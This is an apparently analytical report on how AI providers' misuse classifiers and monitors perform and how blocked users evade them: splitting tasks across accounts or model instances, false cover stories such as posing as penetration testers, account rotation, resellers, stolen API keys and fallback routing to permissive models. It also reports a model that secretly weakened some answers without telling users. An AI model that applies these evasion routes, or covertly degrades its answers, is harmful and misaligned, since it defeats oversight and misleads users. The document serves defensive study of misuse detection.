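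Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to suspend the model because the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It restored the model on 1 July. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. It checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the 85% figure does not measure how much more misuse gets through.

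The system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic still gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5, another of its models, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

Unlike the $10,000 threshold, a classifier can change within weeks, so an evader who finds a weakness may not have long to use it if the company learns of it. Anthropic learned of the June bypass because researchers at Amazon reported it, which a criminal would not have done.

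### How well the classifiers perform

Anthropic published its first detailed results in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. The system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced that design in stages. The researchers first introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, and finally used the probe as the first stage. They paid outsiders to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each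 with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

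The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Assuming the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final version would add less than 1%, so the provider could afford to score every exchange. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage for another check. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million, and these would end in a refusal.

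False refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with the paper's own version of the older design to 0.05% with its new system. The paper compares that 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The two intermediate systems refused even less.

The evidence that the final system is harder to beat is also limited. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. If the final system had been no better than the older design, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the bounties and the questions between systems.

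Bounty programmes give a rough measure of how much work evasion takes. Thirty hours of skilled work is a lot for someone who wants a few phishing emails, but little for a well-funded group planning a large attack. An outside bounty programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of prohibited requests) in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic does not expect to rule such methods out, but aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before people use them at scale.

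Evasion also takes much less effort for everyone else once somebody shares a working method. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this with a score for how easily an attacker could obtain and use the technique.

Tests on prepared examples measure the share of misuse that a classifier stops. The best probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. A classifier that Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in a synthetic test and produced no false positives. That test had only hundreds of cases, too few to rule out a low false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate questions would have a 37% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100, yet it would wrongly flag 10,000 in a million.

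None of these figures measures the share of real misuse that a provider stops, because nobody knows how many unflagged conversations in live traffic were misuse. The examples in a prepared set also come from attackers who were trying to beat an earlier system, whereas new attackers would adapt to the current one.

### Why judging requests one at a time leaves a gap

A classifier that scores each request separately can miss a harmful task split across several requests. Banks had the same problem with split deposits before 1987, when they did not have to add up a customer's deposits. The exchange classifier reduces this problem by reading the whole conversation, but an evader can still spread the work over several conversations or accounts.

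Assessing requests together is harder for an AI provider than adding up deposits is for a bank. Ten deposits of $9,500 always total $95,000, but ten requests that each score 0.1 on a misuse classifier do not amount to one that scores 1, and usually all ten are harmless. To find out whether they belong to one harmful project, the provider has to keep them and read them together.

Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. Some businesses object to a provider storing their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

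### What a visible refusal reveals

A visible refusal lets an evader probe the classifier by rewording the request and trying again. Fable 5 also reveals the classifier's decision when it falls back to a weaker model, because it notifies the user. Text can vary in far more ways than a deposit, so finding the classifier's boundary takes many more tries than finding a bank's alert threshold, but each decision the evader sees still helps locate it.

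Users who aren't told when a request is flagged can't compare it with requests that weren't. Google may log a cloud customer's prompts for investigation if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. In 2025, Anthropic was already running more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts. If a provider closes an account a week after a flagged request, the account's owner may not know which of several hundred requests was responsible.

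Silent reports can also tolerate more false positives. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after answering and give it a priority score for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages leave out any misuse that both systems missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be very disruptive if every flag caused a refusal, since it is 20 times the share of traffic that the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused. In a silent system, the honest user still gets an answer, and a false positive mainly takes up reviewers' time.

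Anthropic also tried a silent, immediate intervention. When Fable 5 launched, it gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers had objected within hours and that the company had apologised and made the safeguard visible. Anthropic's corrected system card confirms that these safeguards are now the same kind as the model's others.

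Secretly weakening answers makes probing harder, because an evader can't easily tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Honest users can't tell either, so they may rely on a bad answer and have no reason to appeal. A silent report avoids that problem because it doesn't change the answer.

But if the provider doesn't block an answer, the evader gets it. If a fraudster needs hundreds of messages over several weeks, the provider may have time to review the reports and close the account before he has done much harm. If one answer would supply a missing step in making a biological weapon, reviewing the report the next day is too late. In that case the provider has to block the answer, even though the block helps the user learn what triggers the classifier.

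## What blocked AI users have been seen to do

Some evaders test a model's safeguards before they begin their main campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 trial requests. Each used a different technique to extract the model's private reasoning, which the lab wanted as training data. The vast majority failed, but the lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked.

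A Russian espionage group automated the same kind of search against antivirus software. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. New detection rules used to slow attackers down by forcing them to develop new tools. Anthropic warns that capable attackers may now get past new rules faster than defenders can write them. In July 2026, Microsoft described how the group infected hotel guests' devices, which confirms part of this case.

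### Splitting tasks and inventing reasons

An Iranian user who wanted spying tools spread the work over free Claude accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The user also broke projects into web-development jobs that each looked harmless, and the safeguards stopped these less consistently. Anthropic gives no success rate for the split requests, so we can't tell how much the splitting helped. Russian-language users of ChatGPT also split up their requests in 2025, asking for help with malware code step by step after the model blocked their direct requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

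A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. It hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

Other users kept the task whole but described it differently. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic had Claude score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. In China, a user connected with the security services asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

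Evasion took very little effort in these cases. Rewording a request takes a few minutes, far less time than splitting a large sum of cash.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers lied about their purpose and split the work into smaller requests. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

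The operators had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful work. They told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results, so no single instance had the full context.

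Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours searching for weaknesses and preparing an attack, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. At its busiest, the campaign made several requests per second.

Because software managed the pieces, splitting the work took the operators much less effort than splitting cash takes a launderer. But they had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes gave them passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

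Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, but the false story had worked long enough for the campaign to get under way. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them. They also notified victims and the authorities, and the company improved its classifiers for detecting hacking.

The bans stopped the group from using those accounts but could not reverse the intrusions. The group appears to have already handed its access to some victims' networks to other teams. Anthropic did not say how many accounts were banned, or whether the group came back or moved to another model.

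### Users who seemed to stop

A case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows that a provider can easily mistake displacement for deterrence. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the user went quiet. If the case had ended there, the refusal would have seemed to have deterred the user.

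At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Investigators found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms. The posts had little effect. The related YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals may have limited the campaign more than the refusal did.

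The user also described a much larger organisation that had 300 operators in one province and ran Chinese models on its own computers. Losing ChatGPT's help with a plan is a minor inconvenience for an organisation of that size.

Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards made the results too poor. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

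Strong safeguards can still reduce harm by displacing users to weaker models that are less useful to them. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks in 2026. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the whole exchange took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's least capable models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help.

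None of these is a confirmed case of someone abandoning a project. Unlike a refusal, a decision to give up usually leaves no record.

### New accounts

The simplest response to a ban is to open more accounts. One man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 invented news stories supporting a political party. Anthropic expects him to try again and has built detectors based on his working habits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports the return of a propaganda operation, probably from Russia.

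Companies have done this on a much larger scale. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of illicit distillation, or covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter restrictions on them, so its account of their motives deserves some caution. OpenAI and Google have complained of similar campaigns.

Anthropic's published figures for three of the labs show how widely those labs spread their traffic. The last column assumes every account was active every day.

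| Company | Requests to Claude in 2026 | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts would stand out by volume alone, but Moonshot's accounts each made six requests a day, which is light use even for an ordinary customer. A limit on each account would have missed Moonshot's network, just as a limit on each depositor would miss a gang that spreads its cash over many depositors.

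Alibaba had also prepared for a ban. It used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic closed the first, which held nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one, and it can demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

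Criminals have already found ways around identity checks elsewhere. A Russian-speaking gang used bots to pass automated identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It also lured people to fake verification pages, had them complete a genuine check, and then took over the verified session.

### Country restrictions and the resale market

Anthropic and OpenAI don't serve customers in Russia, and Anthropic also excludes China and Iran. Many users get past this restriction with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had used VPNs to reach ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The accounts promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a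 new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to register for Claude, but gave themselves away by naming their employers in conversation.

People who don't want to manage this themselves can buy access from a reseller. Resellers open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards, and pass many customers' requests through those accounts. One relay that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer drafted an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

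Many people who evade country restrictions probably just want an ordinary assistant. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A country ban therefore has a side effect similar to the prosecution of shopkeepers for structuring. It gives harmless users a reason to hide, and their payments help fund a network that dangerous users can also use.

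Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model and bill the company for it. Keys often leak through public code, phone apps and websites. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. Custom software rotated the keys and mixed the activist's requests with the key owners' requests. The activist had 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Associates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

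When a provider blocks a stolen key, the company that owns it suffers more than the thief. The thief can easily find another key, but the block also cuts off the company's legitimate software.

Blocked users who buy access from resellers may get the wrong model, lose their passwords or reveal private plans to a stranger. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it said was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. The MiniMax lab set up a shell company that resold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes the lab did this to collect customers' conversations as training data.

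### An operator who came back within days

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Although every related exchange had also been blocked, Anthropic investigated because of the subject and the institute.

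The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent traffic through the United States to hide its origin. It also used a service that does not retain conversations, which left Anthropic with little to examine. The developers knew that refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

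Anthropic banned all the accounts it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed other AI labs and the authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and his customers were still reaching Claude through other companies.

He then improved the fallback. New code sent biology requests to more permissive models, and a test before each release failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had described the problem as excessive refusals. The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude helped edit its research papers, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

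No one got past the classifier, as far as Anthropic could tell, and the most sensitive requests went elsewhere. The ban only delayed the operator by a few days and made him buy new subscriptions, but investigators learned more about the platform from his return than they had in May.

Displaced Parler users had to open accounts on another site, but with the fallback, this platform could send one request to Claude and the next to a competitor without the scientist doing anything. A provider would keep the customer's harmless traffic but no longer see the requests it most needed to monitor.

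Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same kind of research can lead to vaccines. Anthropic also withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The case is good evidence that a determined intermediary can keep operating after a ban, but weaker evidence about people who want to build weapons.

### AI alongside older methods

A ban disrupts an operation less when AI does only a small part of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that relied heavily on methods older than chatbots.

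The Russian operators used an invented person to run a supposed research centre in Latin America. They recruited local staff, who did genuine research and apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that these employees, rather than AI, produced much of what the centre published. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors.

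The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. They also generated social media comments. Across the various efforts, OpenAI found that stories in established news outlets seemed to have reached more people than posts from fake accounts. The most effective part of the work was persuading editors to publish, which a model can assist with but cannot do alone.

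Banning these accounts took away the campaigns' writing assistant but left their contacts, employees and false identities in place. Either campaign could still write its reports by hand or with another model. OpenAI's publication of the details probably did more damage than the ban, because editors who know a journalist is fake will stop printing the articles.

### Open-weight models as a destination

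Blocked users can escape a provider's enforcement most completely by switching to an open-weight model, because there is no account to close and they can remove or train away the model's refusals. However, the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones.

In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models in October 2026 performed about as well as closed models released six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap and come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown again since the summer. On a broader index of abilities, Epoch AI found an average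 gap of four months since January 2026.

Those few months matter a great deal for some evaders and hardly at all for others. A fraudster who wants convincing phishing emails could use a model from 2024. A group looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software gains more from the newest model, because defenders will already have fixed the flaws that older models can find.

The September 2025 espionage campaign shows roughly how much a delay helps. If open-weight models were ten months behind closed ones at the time, the top of AISI's range, they would have matched the campaign's Claude model by about July 2026. A similar group could now use a model that no provider can take away. The group would still need computers powerful enough to run many copies, although The Decoder notes that open-weight models cost much less to run than the closed models they match.

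Recent tests suggest that this option is practical. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An evader who downloads such a model may not have to remove any safeguards.

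Several banned users already had a local model. The Chinese law-enforcement operation used DeepSeek and Qwen. A military researcher in China wrote radar-jamming software with Claude's help and had connected the software to a model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance.

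These users worked for or with states. The evidence on criminals is less direct. The criminal reseller described above replaced Claude with another model, but Anthropic does not say whether that model was open-weight. Criminals have also adopted free software for automated hacking that can work with different models, so they can switch models by changing a setting rather than learning a new tool.

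*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 article in the security newsletter Risky Business, argued that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. This is largely true of last year's abilities but overstated for the newest ones. One gang attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. It would not have gone to such trouble if freely downloadable models were just as good.

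Evasion may itself be narrowing the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that a model trained this way gains abilities without the original's safeguards. If so, companies that get around country restrictions are improving the models that other banned users can turn to. It is unclear how much of the progress comes from this, since the labs also do capable research of their own.

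### Which users the reports leave out

Providers can describe only the users they catch, and they catch some kinds more easily than others. The Iranian propagandists named their own institutions, and the Bangladeshi operator called his program "fake_news_3.py". A more careful user doing the same work might never have appeared in a report. Anthropic found the radio propagandist in the Central African Republic only after outside investigators sent a tip.

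Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Its September 2026 report covers about 40 operations, while the company has banned more than a million accounts in half a year. OpenAI reported disrupting just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. The selection can also suit a company's interests. In June 2026, OpenAI published a case in which Chinese accounts spread the claim that AI data centres raise families' electricity bills, a complaint that also affects OpenAI's own plans to build them.

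The largest gap in the evidence is what users do after a ban. Suppose a provider blocks 1,000 malicious users, of whom 700 give up, 200 move to another model and 100 return under new names. If the provider catches 30 of those who return, it will have 30 cases of persistence to report and no cases of deterrence. It would have the same 30 cases if only 100 users had given up and 800 had moved elsewhere. The reports can therefore establish that each response occurs, but not how common it is.

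Providers can close part of this gap by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. Providers can't share information this way when the user has moved to an open-weight model on a private computer.

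## Behavioural detection across transactions, sessions and accounts

Many evaders avoid detection by making each step look ordinary. Moonshot's accounts each sent Claude about six requests a day, and the hackers of September 2025 gave it tasks that resembled routine security work. Behavioural detection tries to catch them by judging their steps together.

### How pattern detection works

A behavioural system links actions to a person, usually through an account, and keeps a history of those actions. It scores the sequence and refers high scores to someone who can investigate. In a bank, software might compare a shop's cash deposits over a month with what similar shops take in. If the deposits look odd, a bank officer gets an alert and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

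A history helps because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning a fraud, and a certain ambiguous request is three times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest user. If *k* such requests are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives

odds of fraud = (1 / 9,999) × 3*ᵏ*.

The chance that the user is a fraudster is only 0.03% after one request but about 86% after ten, so splitting a task into ten parts does not hide it from a system that monitors all ten.

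The result also depends heavily on whether accounts can be linked to the same person. If the fraudster sends five of the requests from each of two accounts, the chance for each account is only 2.4%. With ten accounts, it falls back to 0.03%.

Real evidence builds up more slowly than this because requests are not independent. A security researcher who sends one ambiguous request will probably send ten, so the tenth adds much less evidence than the first. Someone also has to act on the result, and the cryptocurrency exchanges apparently did not act on the bunching below their screening threshold.

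### What the two US reports lead to

Banks file both CTRs, which are triggered by a threshold, and SARs, which depend on a judgement about behaviour. The same investigators can search both, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) attributes 89.3% of certain criminal cases to SARs, 9.2% to CTRs and the other 1.5% to businesses' reports of large cash payments.

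Those are shares of the cases that began with one of these reports, which made up only 11.7% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025. The IRS does not make clear whether the shares cover that year alone or the three years from 2023. If they hold for 2025, about 10% of all new cases that year began with a SAR and 1% with a CTR.

Banks and other institutions also file far fewer SARs, according to FinCEN.

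| | SARs | CTRs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed, fiscal year 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| Share of IRS cases that began with a report | 89.3% | 9.2% |
| Share of all new IRS cases in 2025 with such a report on the main subject | 79.7% | 66.8% |
| IRS searches, fiscal year 2025 | 2.2 million | 1.0 million |

A SAR seems to have been about 42 times as likely as a CTR to start an IRS case, based on dividing the shares in the second row by the numbers filed. The filings and cases may come from different years, but the number of filings changes little from year to year.

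The ratio exaggerates the advantage of judging behaviour. SARs cover many kinds of fraud that involve no cash, and in each one the filer explains what looked wrong. Investigators also search SARs for leads. According to the IRS (2026), its agents belong to review teams in 94 federal judicial districts, and these teams meet regularly to pick out SARs worth pursuing. The teams look at CTRs too, but a CTR is mostly useful once investigators have a name to search for.

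SARs and CTRs are much closer when used as supporting evidence, as the third row of the table shows. The FBI's figures favour SARs more strongly. In its complex financial crime programme, 5,715 subjects had SARs in fiscal year 2024 and 2,243 had CTRs.

Many of the CTRs that help investigators also depend on a record of the day's earlier transactions. Among the 2025 cases with a CTR on the main subject, 89.1% had at least one that combined several transactions from one day. Before 1987, banks would not have had to file many of those.

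### When banks report too much

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is useful only if it singles someone out. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that fear of penalties leads banks to report so many customers that the reports lose their value. Regulators fine banks for failing to report laundering but not for reporting the innocent, so a bank that is unsure files a report.

In the 2006 working version, Takáts models a bank that receives an imperfect warning signal about each transaction. Let *β* be the chance that a transaction without a warning is laundering anyway, *I* the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. Reporting a transaction that looks clean is worthwhile when

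*βIF* > *c*.

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and a warning signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a warning then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one without a warning has a 0.11% chance. If the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering and a report costs $50, any fine above about $890,000 for failing to report laundering makes it cheaper to report every transaction. Only 1% of the reports would then concern laundering, the same share as in a random sample of transactions.

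Takáts cites fines of $24 million to $50 million, although regulators formally impose them for failures in a bank's procedures, not for a single missed transaction. He suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks more selective.

The US figures are consistent with his theory. SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and the argument assumes that the amount of laundering stayed the same.

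Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks can also improve reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) examined banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

Over-reporting also happens under fixed rules. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes it as one reason US and European policy moved from fixed rules towards judgements of risk.

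Discretion also lets a bank report too little. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) found that banks under more pressure to make profits adopt lax reporting policies and attract criminal customers. A launderer faces the same $10,000 threshold at every bank, but he may find one that asks fewer questions about his pattern of deposits. The system also relies heavily on the judgement of a few institutions, since the ten largest filers submitted about 45% of all SARs in fiscal year 2024.

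### Judging cyclists against their own blood

Professional cycling moved from relying on a fixed limit to comparing riders with their own histories. In the 1990s many riders took erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells and so carry more oxygen. Laboratories had no test for it. In 1997 the sport's governing body, the UCI, began barring men from racing for about two weeks if their haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, exceeded 50%.

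The limit curbed the most extreme doping, but riders could measure their own haematocrit and take EPO until it was just below the limit. They could also dilute their blood before a test. Some riders still misjudged their level. Marco Pantani had to leave the 1999 Giro d'Italia while leading the race, after a test measured his haematocrit at about 52%.

Using the same limit for all riders also treats them unequally. A rider with a natural haematocrit of 41% can raise it by almost nine points before reaching the limit, while a rider with a natural 49% might exceed the limit without doping.

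The athlete biological passport, which the UCI introduced in 2008, compares each new result with the range predicted from the rider's earlier ones. One of its measures is

OFF-score = *Hb* − 60√*R*,

where *Hb* is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, in grams per litre, and *R* is the percentage of red cells that are newly formed. A rider with 150 grams and 1% scores 90. After a course of EPO ends, haemoglobin stays high for a while, but the body makes fewer new cells. With 165 grams and 0.4%, the score is 127.

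The predicted range starts from what is normal among athletes and moves towards the rider's own values as results accumulate. A simplified version uses haematocrit and invented figures. Suppose riders' natural averages have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 3, and each rider's results vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 1.5. After *n* tests with a mean of *x*, the estimate of his natural average is

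(45/3² + *nx*/1.5²) / (1/3² + *n*/1.5²).

| Mean of a rider's first five tests | Estimated natural average | Range that should contain 99% of next results |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 41.2% | 37.0–45.4% |
| 49% | 48.8% | 44.6–53.0% |

A result of 48% would be suspicious for the first rider and ordinary for the second, but both would pass under the fixed limit. At 51%, the second rider would be barred under that limit, although the result is normal for him. In the real system, experts review unusual profiles and consider other explanations, such as illness or training at altitude.

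Mario Zorzoli and Francesca Rossi, who worked on cycling's anti-doping programme, reported in 2010 that the share of blood samples with very high or very low proportions of new red cells fell from around 10% in the early 2000s to 2–3% after the passport began. A urine test for EPO, introduced in the early 2000s, may explain part of the fall. The figures also don't show whether riders stopped doping or learned to do it more carefully.

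Careful doping can escape detection by the passport. In 2011 Michael Ashenden and colleagues published an experiment in which ten volunteers received small injections of EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, roughly the increase from a transfusion of two bags of blood. The passport software flagged none of them while they were taking the drug.

The passport therefore reduces how much a rider can gain undetected, but not to zero. In the simplified example, the first rider could add about four points instead of nine. A rider who was already doping before his first test could gain more, because his baseline would include the effect of the drug.

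Blood has one great advantage over an online account, which is that a rider can't open a second body with a clean record.

### AI monitors that remember earlier requests

A monitor with memory judges a new request together with the user's earlier ones, including those from other sessions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps against users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

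They first needed tasks for which an evader would want a strong model. They generated biology and cybersecurity questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused to answer, that several less restricted strong models agreed on, and that weak models usually got wrong. About 1% of the questions passed all three checks, including 50 on biology.

They then created simulated users, each with 10 to 400 earlier requests. A harmful user's history mixed fragments of the refused questions with harmless requests. The harmless requests came from an easier set of questions on related subjects, which models answer freely.

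A monitor that read only the most recent requests worked when harmful fragments were common, but failed when many harmless requests pushed them out of that set. The better design scored every request as it arrived and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they were. A language model then read the saved requests and judged the user.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small one they had trained for the task. The larger model was probably better at connecting the fragments.

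The monitor would still flag many innocent users. When its cut-off was low enough to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. Memory helped most when harmful requests were rare. With one harmful request in a hundred, 13% of the monitor's flags were correct, compared with 1.5% for a detector without memory. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the monitor classified users and the other detector classified requests. Harmful users are much rarer in real traffic than in the test, so an even larger share of flags would be wrong there, and a flag would be a reason to review an account but not to close it.

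A monitor that remembers earlier requests may still flag misuse too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. On split tasks, monitors that saw the full history had an AUC 0.033 to 0.089 higher than those that saw one message.

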